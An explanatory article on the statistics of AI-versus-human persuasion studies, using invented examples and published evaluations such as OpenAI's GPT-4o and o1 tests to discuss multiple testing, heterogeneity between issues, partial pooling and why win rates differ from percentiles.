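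In their 2024 study of 24 models, Hackenburg and colleagues first estimated each message's persuasive effect separately, then combined the estimates into an overall result using a meta-analysis with random effects for messages, models and issues. The meta-analysis also had to account for shared control groups, because if the control group for one issue happened to give unusually low scores, every message on that issue would look more persuasive than it was.

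A statistical model cannot fix a poor choice of texts. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, criticizes advice on sampling stimuli for focusing on how many to use and paying little attention to how researchers choose them. It favors choosing stimuli so that any effect comes from the cause researchers mean to study. If a hundred AI texts were all twice as long as the human ones, a study would estimate the average difference precisely, but length alone might explain that difference. To support a general claim about AI and human writers, a study needs enough texts and a fair match between them.

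### Weighting the issues

An average also depends on how much each issue counts. In the invented example from the start, the AI led by 3 points on cycle lanes and trailed by 3 on school uniforms, which averages to zero if the issues count equally. But if 900 people read about cycle lanes and only 100 about uniforms, averaging over readers gives the AI a lead of 2.4 points (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3), even though no reader's answer has changed.

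Researchers often weight estimates by their precision, so that noisier ones count for less. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), which reports several chatbot experiments, uses this method for some of its results. Precision weighting is the most efficient method if all the estimates measure the same underlying number, but if the true difference varies between issues, it pulls the average towards the issues with the most readers.

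A random-effects analysis partly corrects for this. It adds the variation between issues and texts to each issue's reader noise before setting the weights, which makes the weights more equal. With τ = 2, ω = 1.5 and σ = 12 as before, and each issue's readers split evenly between AI and human texts, the result for cycle lanes and uniforms falls from +2.4 to about +0.7. All these methods give the same result if every issue has the same number of readers and texts, which is a good reason to design a study that way.

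Researchers sometimes deliberately assign more readers to some models than to others. In the 2024 study, Hackenburg and colleagues sorted their models into four groups by size and gave each group the same share of readers. The group with the smallest models had fourteen, while the two groups with the largest models had two each. Half of the people who read an AI message therefore read one by four of the 24 models, so a plain average over readers would mostly have reflected large models.

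Researchers could also weight issues by how much they matter outside the study, for example by how often they come up in election campaigns. But weighting only changes how much each issue in the study counts towards the average. Anthropic mostly left out familiar, polarised disputes, so no weighting could make its average a good estimate for abortion or gun control.

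## Could the individual wins be chance?

If GPT-4o had been exactly as persuasive as the professional writers in all twelve of OpenAI's comparisons, it would still have come out ahead in some of them, because chance would have given it the more persuadable readers. OpenAI did not say what it meant by "exceeded", so the calculation has to cover each rule it might have used.

If the comparisons are independent and luck gives the AI the same probability p of winning each one, the binomial formula gives the probability of exactly k wins:

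P(k wins) = C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k)

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k comparisons the AI wins. The other two terms are the probability that it wins those k and the probability that it loses the rest.

### Three wins under different rules

If a win only requires a higher raw estimate, an equally persuasive AI wins each comparison with probability p = 1/2, and wins six of the twelve on average. There are 4,096 equally likely patterns of wins and losses. One has no wins, 12 have one, 66 have two and 220 have three, so the probability of three or fewer wins is 299/4,096, or 7.3%. Three wins would be low for an equally persuasive AI, but not low enough to rule out that the AI is equally persuasive.

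An AI that is worse than the professionals in all twelve instances could easily get three raw wins. If it trailed by 1 point in each instance and each measured difference had a standard error of 2 points (both invented numbers), it would still come out ahead in any one instance 31% of the time. On average, it would win 3.7 of the twelve.

The result is very different if OpenAI counted only statistically significant leads. A *one-sided test* checks for a lead in one direction only, here the AI's. At the 5% level, an equally persuasive AI has a 5% chance of a false win in each instance, or an average of 0.6 false wins across all twelve. The formula gives a probability of 54.0% for no wins, 34.1% for one, 9.9% for two and 2.0% for three or more. Because the chance of at least one false win is 46%, a single significant win among twelve would be very weak evidence that the AI was more persuasive.

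Researchers more often use a two-sided test at the 5% level, which splits the 5% between the two directions and leaves a 2.5% chance of a false AI win. Across twelve tests, an AI that is only as persuasive as humans would get 0.3 wins on average, and three or more only 0.3% of the time. The European medicines regulator's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (EMEA, 2002) uses the same arithmetic. It gives the example of five subgroups tested at 2.5% each, which produce at least one false positive 12% of the time. With twelve tests, the figure is 26%.

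If the three wins were statistically significant, luck with readers is unlikely to explain all of them, although it could still explain one. It would be even less likely to explain all three if GPT-4o was behind on average, because false wins are rarer for an AI that is really behind.

OpenAI may instead have required a minimum lead. If the minimum was 2 points and the standard error was also 2 (again invented), an AI exactly as persuasive as humans would win three or more instances 29% of the time. With more precise data, the same minimum would make this less likely.

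### Two wins from one weak article

The binomial formula assumes that the twelve comparisons are independent, but OpenAI probably compared each human article with both a GPT-4o article and a chatbot, so the two results for each human article would not be independent.

Suppose the estimates for the AI article, the chatbot and the human article each have variance s². The difference between either AI estimate and the human estimate then has variance 2s², half of it from the human estimate. Both differences share that half, so their covariance is s² and their correlation is s²/(2s²) = 0.5. *Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control* (Kudenchuk and Hallstrom, 2008) gives the general formula as 1/(1 + k), where k is the size of the shared group relative to each of the others. Doubling the number of people who read the human article would lower the correlation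 to one third.

With a correlation of 0.5 and no true difference, the AI is equally likely to get zero, one or two raw wins against each human article. Six articles give 3⁶ = 729 equally likely patterns, and 78 of them (10.7%) contain three or fewer wins.

Significant wins are also more likely to occur together when two AI formats are compared with the same human article. At the 5% level, the chance that both formats falsely beat the article is 1.2%, compared with 0.25% if they had separate human baselines. Howard, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Recommendations on multiple testing adjustment in multi-arm trials*, found a similar increase for medical treatments that share a control group, from 0.06% to 0.46% at the 2.5% level. Sharing a baseline doesn't change the average number of false wins, but more experiments have none and more have several. For the six pairs, the chance of at least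 one false win at the 5% level falls from 46% to 42%, while the chance of three or more rises.

| Rule for a win | Average wins by luck | Outcome | Probability if independent | Probability if pairs share a human article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher raw estimate | 6 | Three or fewer | 7.3% | 10.7% |
| One-sided test at 5% | 0.6 | Three or more | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| One-sided test at 2.5% | 0.3 | Three or more | 0.3% | 0.7% |

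Sharing articles makes three significant wins somewhat less impressive, but luck alone would still rarely produce them.

Kudenchuk and Hallstrom think a shared control group misled doctors in a trial that compared a heart drug and an implanted defibrillator with a single placebo group. Both treatments appeared to do worse in patients with more severe heart failure. Across seven subgroups, the results for the two treatments had a correlation of 0.92, but sharing a placebo group should have produced a correlation of about 0.55. Because the treatments had very different effects overall, Kudenchuk and Hallstrom suspected that the common pattern came from chance variation among the placebo patients. They point out that a subgroup finding is more credible when only one of the treatments shows it.

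The same check would help with GPT-4o, if OpenAI said which instances the AI won. Two wins against the same professional article would be some evidence that the article was weak. But the AI article and the chatbot came from the same model, which might argue that side well. Testing both against a second human article would help separate the two explanations.

### Correcting for twelve tests

The binomial calculation can show whether the number of wins is surprising, but not which individual wins to believe. The table below gives twelve invented differences, in points, that average exactly zero. Each has a standard error of 2, and they are treated as independent. The p-values are for one-sided tests of an AI lead.

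| Instance (invented) | Difference | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | 0.0062 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 2 | +4.5 | 0.0122 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 |
| 3 | +4 | 0.0228 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
| 4 | +0.5 | 0.4013 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5000 | 0.0063 | 0.0208 |
| 6 | −0.5 | 0.5987 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 |
| 7 | −1 | 0.6915 | 0.0083 | 0.0292 |
| 8 | −1.5 | 0.7734 | 0.0100 | 0.0333 |
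| 9 | −2 | 0.8413 | 0.0125 | 0.0375 |
| 10 | −2.5 | 0.8944 | 0.0167 | 0.0417 |
| 11 | −3 | 0.9332 | 0.0250 | 0.0458 |
| 12 | −3.5 | 0.9599 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

The AI has three *nominal wins*, meaning wins by a test that does not correct for the other eleven tests. All three p-values are below 0.025.

Statisticians have many ways to make that allowance. Hemerik's introduction to the subject, *Multiple Testing* (2026), explains that some methods limit the *familywise error rate*, the probability of getting any false positives. More lenient methods limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the results that researchers declare significant.

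The Bonferroni correction limits the familywise error rate by dividing the 5% level by the number of tests. Each p-value must be below 0.05/12 = 0.0042, which here takes a lead of about 5.3 points. The largest lead in the table is 5, so no win survives. (Bonferroni does not fully undo the clustering from a shared baseline. With two treatments and one control group, Howard and colleagues found that two false wins remained about three times as likely after the correction as in separate, uncorrected trials.)

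Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and is never stricter. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, stopping at the first failure. In the table, it stops at the first comparison because the smallest p-value, 0.0062, is above 0.05/12, or about 0.0042.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate. It compares the smallest p-value with 1 × 0.05/12, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/12, and so on. It then finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold and accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. None of the twelve p-values meets its threshold, so this method also rejects all three wins. If the third lead had been 4.5 points instead of 4, its p-value would have been 0.0122, just below its threshold of 0.0125, and all three wins would have survived.

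The evidence that the AI leads on at least one issue can be stronger than the evidence for any particular lead. None of the wins in the invented table survives, yet an equally persuasive AI would get three or more nominal wins only 2.0% of the time. The statistician John Tukey taught his students to compare the number of significant results with the number that luck would produce. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) retells his story of a young psychologist who is proud of 11 significant results from 250 tests, until a senior colleague points out that luck alone would produce 12.5. The invented table has three wins where luck would produce 0.6, so a reader could reasonably suspect that the AI is better on some issues without being able to say which.

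### Why wins shrink when researchers repeat the test

Even when a win is real, its estimated size is probably too large. In the invented table, a difference has to reach about 3.3 points to be a nominal win. If the AI's true lead in some instance were 1 point, it would win only when chance added at least 2.3 points. This would happen in about 13% of experiments, and the average estimated lead in those would be 4.3 points.

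If the true difference were zero, wins that occurred by chance would still average 4.1 points. The three wins in the table average 4.5 points, so their size is little evidence that they are real.

This exaggeration is known as the *winner's curse*. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) proves that it gets worse as statistical power falls or the threshold for significance gets stricter. Corrections for multiple tests make the threshold stricter, so they increase the exaggeration. Under Bonferroni, a true lead of 1 point would rarely be significant, but when it was, the average estimate would be 6.0 points.

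Low power also makes the confidence intervals around significant results less reliable. Van Zwet and Cator showed that when power is below 50%, these 95% intervals contain the true value less than 95% of the time. For nominal wins with a true lead of 1 point, they contain it about 80% of the time.

In studies with very low statistical power, a significant result can even be in the wrong direction. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites Gelman and Carlin's simulation of a study with 6% power, in which significant results overstated the true effect by a factor of 9.7 on average and 24% had the wrong sign. The guide adds that researchers tend to use the inflated estimate to decide how many people a follow-up needs, recruit far too few, and then report that the original finding failed to replicate. In the example above, detecting the true lead of 1 point would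 take about 18 times as many readers as detecting a lead of 4.3 points.

The remedy is to test the winning instances again on new people, as with a prompt picked because it scored best, and to use enough people to detect a much smaller lead. If the AI has no true lead in any of twelve independent instances, the chance that at least one produces a false win at the 5% level in both experiments is about 3%.

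To support a claim about professional writers in general, the retest has to use new articles as well as new readers. Hackenburg and colleagues took a similar precaution with their overall result by estimating the AI's persuasive effect separately in three studies. When new data are not available, van Zwet and Cator recommend shrinking the estimates, which means pulling noisy results towards a more plausible value.

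### When a missed danger costs more than a false alarm

Correcting for multiple tests makes real wins harder to detect. If the AI truly led by 4 points in an instance with a standard error of 2, an uncorrected test at the 5% level would detect the lead 64% of the time. Bonferroni's threshold for twelve tests would reduce that to 26%.

Some epidemiologists therefore object to correcting by default. *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions* (Rothman, 2014) calls it "absurd" to accept more missed effects in exchange for fewer false positives without estimating how common and how harmful each error is. *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism* (Greenland and Hofman, 2019) argues that the Bonferroni correction makes sense only if real effects are very unlikely and false positives are vastly more harmful than missed effects.

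Suppose that in a hypothetical experiment the AI truly leads by 4 points in two of twelve instances and ties in the other ten. Compared with uncorrected tests at the 5% level, the Bonferroni correction prevents an average of 0.46 false wins per experiment but misses an average of 0.75 more real leads. The correction is therefore worthwhile only if a false win is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as a missed lead.

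In a test for dangerous persuasion, missing a real danger is probably worse than raising a false alarm. A false alarm might lead to another experiment or a delayed release, but a miss could give propagandists a powerful tool. EMEA makes a similar exception for drug safety, calling correction for multiple tests "counterproductive for considerations of safety" when researchers run many tests to flag possible harms. Benda (2017), in *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, a presentation on the later European guideline, adds that regulators aim to show that harm is absent, and that failing to prove harm does not show this.

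Correcting for multiple comparisons makes a significant result harder to get. That hurts a drug company, which normally wants one, but helps an AI company that hopes to show its model is safe and would rather not find any wins.

The number of tests still matters. Greenland and Hofman also warn that making no adjustment for it is likely to mislead in broad exploratory searches. A company that treated any nominal win among twelve tests as a sign of danger would raise a false alarm for nearly half of all models that were only as persuasive as the human writers.

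*Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group* (Molloy, White and colleagues, 2022) suggests deciding whether to correct for multiple tests by whether they support the same claim. Nobody corrects a medical trial for unrelated trials in the same journal issue. Likewise, someone who cares only about immigration, and chose that topic in advance, has no reason to correct for the tests on abortion. But if a win on any topic would be enough to claim that GPT-4o can out-persuade professionals, all twelve tests support the same claim, and researchers should allow for the number of tests.

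Limiting the false discovery rate is a possible compromise, and *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials* (Wason and Robertson, 2020) favours it for trials of several treatments. Raising the limit from 5% to 10% doubles the Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds, and all three wins in the invented table then pass. An evaluator worried about misuse could reasonably flag all three, then retest them before announcing that the AI is better on any particular issue.

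## How can AI tie on average and still be better on some issues?

To find out whether an average tie hides real wins and losses, statisticians treat each result as the sum of three parts:

observed difference = overall mean + real deviation of the instance + sampling noise

The overall mean is the AI's average lead across all instances of the kind the study covers. The real deviation is the gap between one instance's true difference and that mean, and it would remain even if millions of people read the texts. Sampling noise is the variation that comes from which readers happen to be in each group. As in a mixed-effects model, the real deviations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of τ.

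Medical researchers use this *random-effects model* to combine trials of the same treatment. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) complain in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* that most of these researchers report only the mean, which is an incomplete summary when the true effects vary. The same methods work with issues in place of trials.

### Three ways to get a tie with some wins

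The AI's wins could be due to chance alone. In that case, the AI and the humans are equally persuasive in all twelve instances, and if researchers repeated the experiment with new readers, the AI would win in different instances.

AI can tie with humans on average when it is really better on some issues and worse on others, because these differences cancel out. If a study were repeated with the same texts, the AI would tend to win on the same issues again.

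The AI could have a small lead in every instance that a test of the average fails to detect. Suppose the lead is 1 point and each measured difference has a standard error of 2 (invented numbers). The average of twelve instances then has a standard error of 0.58, and a two-sided test at the 5% level would miss the lead in 59% of studies. The AI would still get an average of 1.5 nominal wins, counting one-sided tests at 5%, and would be ahead by raw estimate in about eight of the twelve instances. If OpenAI's three wins were raw ones, a small general lead explains them poorly, because the AI would be ahead in three or fewer instances only 0.2% of the time.

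An AI can also be better on some issues and worse on none, yet still appear to tie on average. If it leads by 4 points in three instances and exactly ties in the other nine, its true average lead is 1 point, and in a study of this size the result would usually count as a tie.

### Do the instances really differ?

In the invented table of twelve differences, the three largest AI leads are 5, 4.5 and 4 points, and the other nine results are between +0.5 and −3.5. The average is zero, and each result has a standard error of 2. None of the three leads is statistically significant after correcting for twelve tests, but we can also test whether the twelve results vary more than they would from noise alone.

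The usual measure is Cochran's Q. *From review to synthesis*, a guide to meta-analysis, gives the formula:

Q = Σ (difference − average)² / (standard error)²

In the table, the squared distances from the average add up to 96.5, and each squared standard error is 4, so Q = 96.5/4 = 24.1. If the instances did not really differ, Q would average 11, which is one less than the number of instances (the degrees of freedom). Noise alone would produce a Q of 24.1 or more only about 1% of the time, so the instances probably do differ. This is a single test of all twelve results together, so it needs no correction for multiple tests.

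A nonsignificant Q would have been much less informative, because in a study like this one the Q test would miss a true τ of 2 45% of the time.

I² converts Q into the share of the observed variation that comes from real differences:

I² = (Q − 11)/Q = (24.1 − 11)/24.1 = 54%

I² depends on the size of the study, though people often take it as a measure of how much the effects vary. With four times as many readers and the same issues and texts, each standard error would be 1 instead of 2, and I² would rise to about 83%. Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues showed this in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead* (2008) by simulating larger and larger versions of real trials. I² climbed to nearly 100% while the estimated heterogeneity stayed the same on average. In *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* (2025), Higgins, who helped invent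 the index, and López-López recommend reporting τ to describe how much effects vary.

We estimate τ by subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance. The twelve differences have a variance of 96.5/11 = 8.8. Noise accounts for 4 of that, which leaves 4.8 for variation in the true differences. The square root of 4.8 gives τ = 2.2 points. If the true differences follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within 2.2 points of the mean.

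Twelve results give only a rough estimate of τ. One of the standard methods that Higgins and López-López list gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 4.6 points. If τ were 0.6, the AI would hardly ever lead or trail by more than about a point, but if it were 4.6, leads of 5 points would be fairly common.

### The best guess for each instance

The largest lead in the table is 5 points, but the top result of twelve has probably had some luck. *Partial pooling* corrects for this by pulling each result towards the average:

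pooled estimate = average + [τ² / (τ² + standard error²)] × (difference − average)

The fraction in brackets is 4.8/8.8, or 0.54, so the 5-point lead shrinks to 2.7. (The fraction equals I² here only because all the standard errors are the same.) If that instance had had more readers and a standard error of 1, the lead would have shrunk only to 4.1, and with a standard error of 4, it would have shrunk to 1.1.

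The result depends heavily on τ, as the next table shows for the three wins and the largest loss.

| Instance (invented) | Raw difference | Pooled, if τ = 0.6 | Pooled, if τ = 2.2 | Pooled, if τ = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | +0.5 | +2.7 | +4.2 |
| 2 | +4.5 | +0.4 | +2.4 | +3.8 |
| 3 | +4 | +0.4 | +2.2 | +3.4 |
| 12 | −3.5 | −0.3 | −1.9 | −2.9 |

If τ is 2.2, the probability that the AI truly leads is about 96% in instance 1, 95% in instance 2 and 92% in instance 3. These probabilities are consistent with all three wins failing the Bonferroni correction, which sets a much stricter standard. But if τ is only 0.6, the probability for instance 1 falls to about 71%.

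When Hackenburg and colleagues applied partial pooling to their 318 estimates of individual human persuaders, none of the persuaders outperformed the AI, not even the three who had looked significantly better before pooling.

Partial pooling makes sense only if researchers had no reason beforehand to expect a bigger AI lead in one instance than in another. OpenAI's instances may fail this condition, because half of them probably involved a chatbot. Pulling the chatbot results towards the chatbot average and the article results towards the article average would be better. If an evaluator was especially worried about one issue from the start, there is a case for leaving it out of the pooling. Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles (2014) report in *Detecting Qualitative Interaction* that Dixon and Simon gave that advice for subgroups of patients in 1991.

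The bell curve is also an assumption, and twelve noisy results are too few to show whether it is right. In the table, the three wins average +4.5 and the other nine results average −1.5, with a gap between the two groups, but it is easy to find a gap in any twelve numbers after sorting them. If there really were two kinds of issue, it would be wrong to pull the wins towards zero, and the best guess for each would be close to 4.5 instead of 2.2 to 2.7.

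### The average and the next issue

In the invented results, the 95% interval for the overall mean is about ±1.9 points. The 95% interval for the true difference on a new issue, called a *prediction interval*, is about ±5.2 points.

The mean's standard error is √(8.8/12) = 0.85. With only twelve instances, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.2 instead of the usual 1.96, which gives ±1.9. This is the interval for judging whether the AI is better than humans across issues in general.

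A campaign that plans to use the AI on one new issue has a different question. The true difference there could lie well above or below the mean, so the prediction interval has to include τ as well:

average ± 2.2 × √(τ² + standard error of the average²) = 0 ± 2.2 × √(4.8 + 0.7) = ±5.2

With a thousand issues instead of twelve, and the same τ, the interval for the mean would shrink to ±0.2, but the prediction interval would shrink only to ±4.3 because the issues would still differ. So even a precisely estimated tie on average is compatible with large leads on particular issues.

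Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) give a medical example in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*. Across 22 studies of exercise programmes for people with heart failure, quality of life improved by an average of 7.4 points on a 105-point questionnaire, with an interval from 4.5 to 10.3. The prediction interval ran from a 5-point worsening to a 20-point improvement. The researchers suggest also reporting how often an effect would be large enough to matter. They estimate an improvement of at least 5 points in 65% of cases and a worsening of at least 5 points in 2.6%.

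For the invented table, the same calculation gives AI a lead of at least 3 points on about 11% of new issues and humans a lead that large on another 11%. All the uncertainty in τ carries over to these percentages, and they apply only to issues comparable to those in the study.

The prediction interval describes the true difference on a new issue, but an experiment measuring that difference would add its own noise. If the experiment's standard error were also 2 points, the measured difference could fall anywhere within about ±6.8 points.

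### A win on one issue and no win on another

A study can find a significant AI lead on immigration and no significant difference on abortion without showing that the AI is better at arguing about immigration than about abortion.

Gelman and Stern (2006) explained the mistake in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*. In their example, one effect is 25 and another is 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first is significant (p = 0.012, compared with 0.32 for the second). But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14, so it is not significant (p = 0.29). In *Banishing "Black/White Thinking"*, Born (2019) describes showing these numbers to neuroscience students as results for two drugs. Most vote that the first drug is significantly better.

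In the invented table, instance 1 (+5) is a nominal win and instance 4 (+0.5) is not. The 4.5-point gap between them has a standard error of 2.8, so its two-sided p-value is 0.11. Even very different p-values can come from similar results. A p-value of 0.005 usually counts as strong evidence and one of 0.2 as none, but the estimates behind them are only about 1.5 standard errors apart, according to the blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019).

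To show that two issues differ, researchers have to choose the pair in advance and test the gap between them directly. The highest and lowest results in the table are 8.5 points apart, with a standard error of 2.8. That would be strong evidence of a difference if researchers had chosen that pair in advance, but it is the pair with the largest gap out of 66. With twelve results, noise alone would produce a largest gap of about 6.5 points on average, and one of 8.5 or more about one time in ten. Q avoids this problem by using all twelve results at once.

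If OpenAI counted only significant leads as wins, the three wins and nine other results would not by themselves show that GPT-4o was better at some topics than others. If the company published the twelve differences, their standard errors, and which ones shared a human article, outsiders could check whether it was.

### Does the lead change sides?

Q can detect that the differences vary, but it doesn't show that the AI is better on some issues and worse on others. The AI might be ahead on every issue, by 1 point on some and 6 on others. Medical statisticians call a difference that changes direction a *qualitative interaction*, because it means that different patients should get different treatments.

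Gail and Simon published a test for it in 1985. For each instance, we divide the difference by its standard error and square the result. We then add these values separately for the instances where the AI leads and those where the humans lead. If one side were truly never behind, the other side's leads would be noise and their total would be small. The test therefore uses the smaller total.

In the invented table, the totals are 15.38 for the AI's leads and 8.75 for the humans'. With twelve instances, the smaller total must exceed 12.6 to be significant at the 5% level, so this result is not significant. The formula in SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, gives a p-value of 0.17. The two totals add up to 24.1, so even an equal split would not have been significant. Higgins and colleagues warn that such tests have poor power in typical situations.

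An evaluator worried about dangerous persuasion, however, mainly needs to know whether the AI truly leads anywhere, and much less whether humans lead somewhere else. For the invented table, a one-sided version of the test, which checks whether the AI's leads could all be noise, gives a p-value of 0.025. The same test for the humans' leads gives 0.21. The table therefore provides fairly good evidence that the AI is really better in at least one instance, but only weak evidence that it is really worse in any.

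Bayman and colleagues discuss a medical trial with a similar pattern. Surgeons cooled some patients during operations on burst blood vessels in the brain. Cooling made little difference overall, with good outcomes for 66% of cooled patients and 63% of the others. Among men the figures were 69% and 57%, and among women 64% and 66%. A test for any difference in cooling's effect between the sexes was significant (p = 0.03), but the Gail–Simon test was not (p > 0.2).

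Bayman and colleagues calculated the probability that cooling actually helped one sex and harmed the other. The data raised it from 16% to 64%. But the probability that cooling did both by a medically important amount, which they set at 10 percentage points, was practically zero. Realistically, cooling either made no important difference to anyone, or helped men and made no important difference to women. An AI that was really better on three issues and not really worse on the other nine would fit the same pattern.

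### What could make the AI better on some issues?

The simplest explanation is that the human text on that issue happened to be weak. In the earlier invented example, texts by the same source on the same issue varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With one text per side, this variation would add 2 × 1.5² = 4.5 to the variance of the difference. The real variance in the table is only 4.8, so differences between individual texts could explain nearly all of it, and the AI might have no special strength on any issue.

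Researchers can check whether an AI won on an issue only because the human article was weak by testing several AI texts and several human texts on each issue. If the AI beats one human article on immigration but not the other four, it probably won because that article was weak. This needs more writers but not necessarily more readers, because 500 people who would all have read one article can be split into five groups of 100 that each read a different one.

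The AI may also know more than the writers about some topics. A professional writer who has covered abortion for years may need no help on that topic but could struggle to find good evidence on the minimum wage. Researchers could test this by thoroughly briefing a random subset of the writers, perhaps with the same facts the AI used. If the AI's lead shrinks against the briefed writers, especially on technical topics, knowledge is a likely cause. Comparing the AI's lead on technical and familiar topics without briefing anyone would be weaker evidence, because the topics also differ in how firmly people hold their views.

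Hackenburg and colleagues used this kind of experiment to test a different explanation, the speed and length of the AI's replies. They had one version of the AI write messages of about 51 words and spend about 92 seconds on each, roughly matching the debaters. The unrestricted AI led debaters who had trained against it by 4.1 points, but the restricted version had no lead (0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6). They changed the AI's output but kept the issues the same, so the choice of issues can't explain the difference.

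The direction of the argument could matter too. A model might write a stronger case for raising the minimum wage than against it, because of its training or because one side's arguments suit its style. If it beats human writers by 3 points in one direction and trails them by 3 in the other, the issue as a whole looks like a tie. A fair test has the same people argue both sides of every issue, so that neither side has better human writers. The gap between the two AI-human differences has twice the variance of either difference alone, so measuring it with the same precision takes twice as many readers per direction.

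Researchers have weaker evidence for a cause when they look for it after seeing the results. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain why their twelve comparisons of AI and humans disagreed. The AI model, the subject area and the format (single message or conversation) had no significant effect individually, but together they appeared to explain 82% of the real variation. Hölbling and colleagues cautioned that this could be overfitting, where a statistical model with many adjustable parts matches the quirks of a small data set. Overfitting is easy with only twelve comparisons and a list of plausible causes.

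## What do win rates and percentiles tell us?

In September 2024, a month after publishing the GPT-4o results, OpenAI changed how it tested persuasion. Its new tests with human readers asked them to rate how persuasive the texts were, instead of measuring whether their opinions changed. OpenAI then reported the AI's *win rate*, which is how often the AI text got a higher rating than the human text.

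### OpenAI's Reddit test

The human texts came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about four million members. Someone posts an opinion, for example that guests should take their shoes off by default, and explains their reasons. Other users argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their view.

For its system card on o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, OpenAI (2024) collected posts from the forum along with persuasive human replies, and had its models write replies to the same kind of post. Evaluators read a post with either a human or an AI reply and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 ratings and calculated the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply was rated higher than a randomly chosen human one. It called this the AI's "percentile" relative to humans.

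GPT-4o, o1 and two related models all scored about 80–90%. OpenAI said a score above the 95th percentile would be clearly superhuman, and that no model had scored that high. In January 2025, OpenAI (2025) put o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, in the same range. Ars Technica, a technology news site, headlined its story *OpenAI: Our models are more persuasive than 82% of Reddit users*.

The scores are not very stable. In the first version of OpenAI's *o1 system card*, from September 2024, GPT-3.5 scored 50.2% and the released version of o1-mini scored 69.5%. Ars Technica later reported 38 and 77 for the same two models. GPT-3.5 was already old by then and is unlikely to have become less persuasive within months, so the posts, the human replies or the raters had probably changed. GPT-3.5's 12-point drop is larger than the full width of the 80–90% range.

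### Why a win rate is not a percentile

Suppose that the ratings of AI replies and human replies both follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. The win rate then depends only on the gap between the two averages:

win rate = Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation))

Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. The √2 is there because the AI reply and the human reply both vary. A win rate of 80% corresponds to a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations, and 90% to about 1.8.

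With a gap of 1.2 standard deviations, the average AI reply has a higher rating than 88% of human replies, but the AI's win rate is 80%. The win rate is lower because it also includes the AI's weaker replies, which often lose. A win rate of 95%, OpenAI's threshold for superhuman performance, would put the average AI reply at the 99th percentile of human replies.

Noise in the ratings widens the discrepancy. Two people can give the same reply a 2 and a 4, so a better text does not always get a better rating. Suppose the quality of human texts has a standard deviation of 1, and every AI text is exactly as good as the human text at the 95th percentile, which is 1.645 above the average. If each rating adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between an AI rating and a human rating has a variance of 3 (1 from the quality of the human text and 2 from the noise). The win rate is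 then Φ(1.645/√3), or about 83%.

| Standard deviation of the noise (invented) | Win rate if every AI text equals the 95th-percentile human text | Human percentile the AI texts must equal to get a 95% win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95th |
| 0.5 | 91% | 97.8th |
| 1 | 83% | 99.8th |
| 2 | 71% | above the 99.9999th |

An AI that truly wrote at the 95th percentile could therefore score 83%, in the same range as GPT-4o and o1. To pass OpenAI's mark in that case, the AI would need each of its texts to be better than 99.8% of human texts.

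The noise also depends on how researchers run the test. Averaging four people's ratings of each text would cut the noise from 1 to 0.5 and raise the win rate from 83% to 91%, with no change to the texts. OpenAI did not say how many people rated each reply.

### Ties, tiny wins and what the raters were asked

On a five-point scale, many AI and human replies get the same rating. The next table shows invented ratings for both.

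| Rating (invented) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replies | 2% | 8% | 25% | 40% | 25% |
| Human replies | 15% | 25% | 35% | 20% | 5% |

A random AI reply beats a random human reply 65% of the time, ties 20% of the time and loses 15% of the time. The win rate is 65% if OpenAI's definition is taken literally, 75% if each tie counts as half a win, and 81% if researchers drop the ties. OpenAI did not explain how it handled ties, so this choice could account for at least some of the gap between a model's win rate and the 95% mark.

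A win rate also gives a narrow win as much weight as a large one. In another invented example, an AI beats the human text by 0.1 points in 80% of pairs and loses by 1 point in the other 20%. Its win rate is 80%, but it scores 0.12 points lower on average.

These scores also measure perceived persuasiveness, not attitude change. OpenAI's evaluators graded the replies with a rubric and, unlike the poster who awards a delta, may not have held the opinion being challenged. OpenAI still described o1 as about level with human writers, although a score of 80–90% would put it 1.2 to 1.8 standard deviations ahead if ratings followed bell curves.

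### Comparing models with each other

OpenAI ran another test that had no human texts. People saw two short political messages by different models, both written from the same prompt and for the same side, and picked the one they found more persuasive. In December 2024, people preferred o1's message to GPT-4o's in 47.1% of comparisons. A month later, OpenAI reported 53.3%. OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o, so the version used in the comparison may have changed. The difference could also be due to chance. OpenAI did not give the number of comparisons, and it takes about 900 to distinguish 53.3% from an even split.

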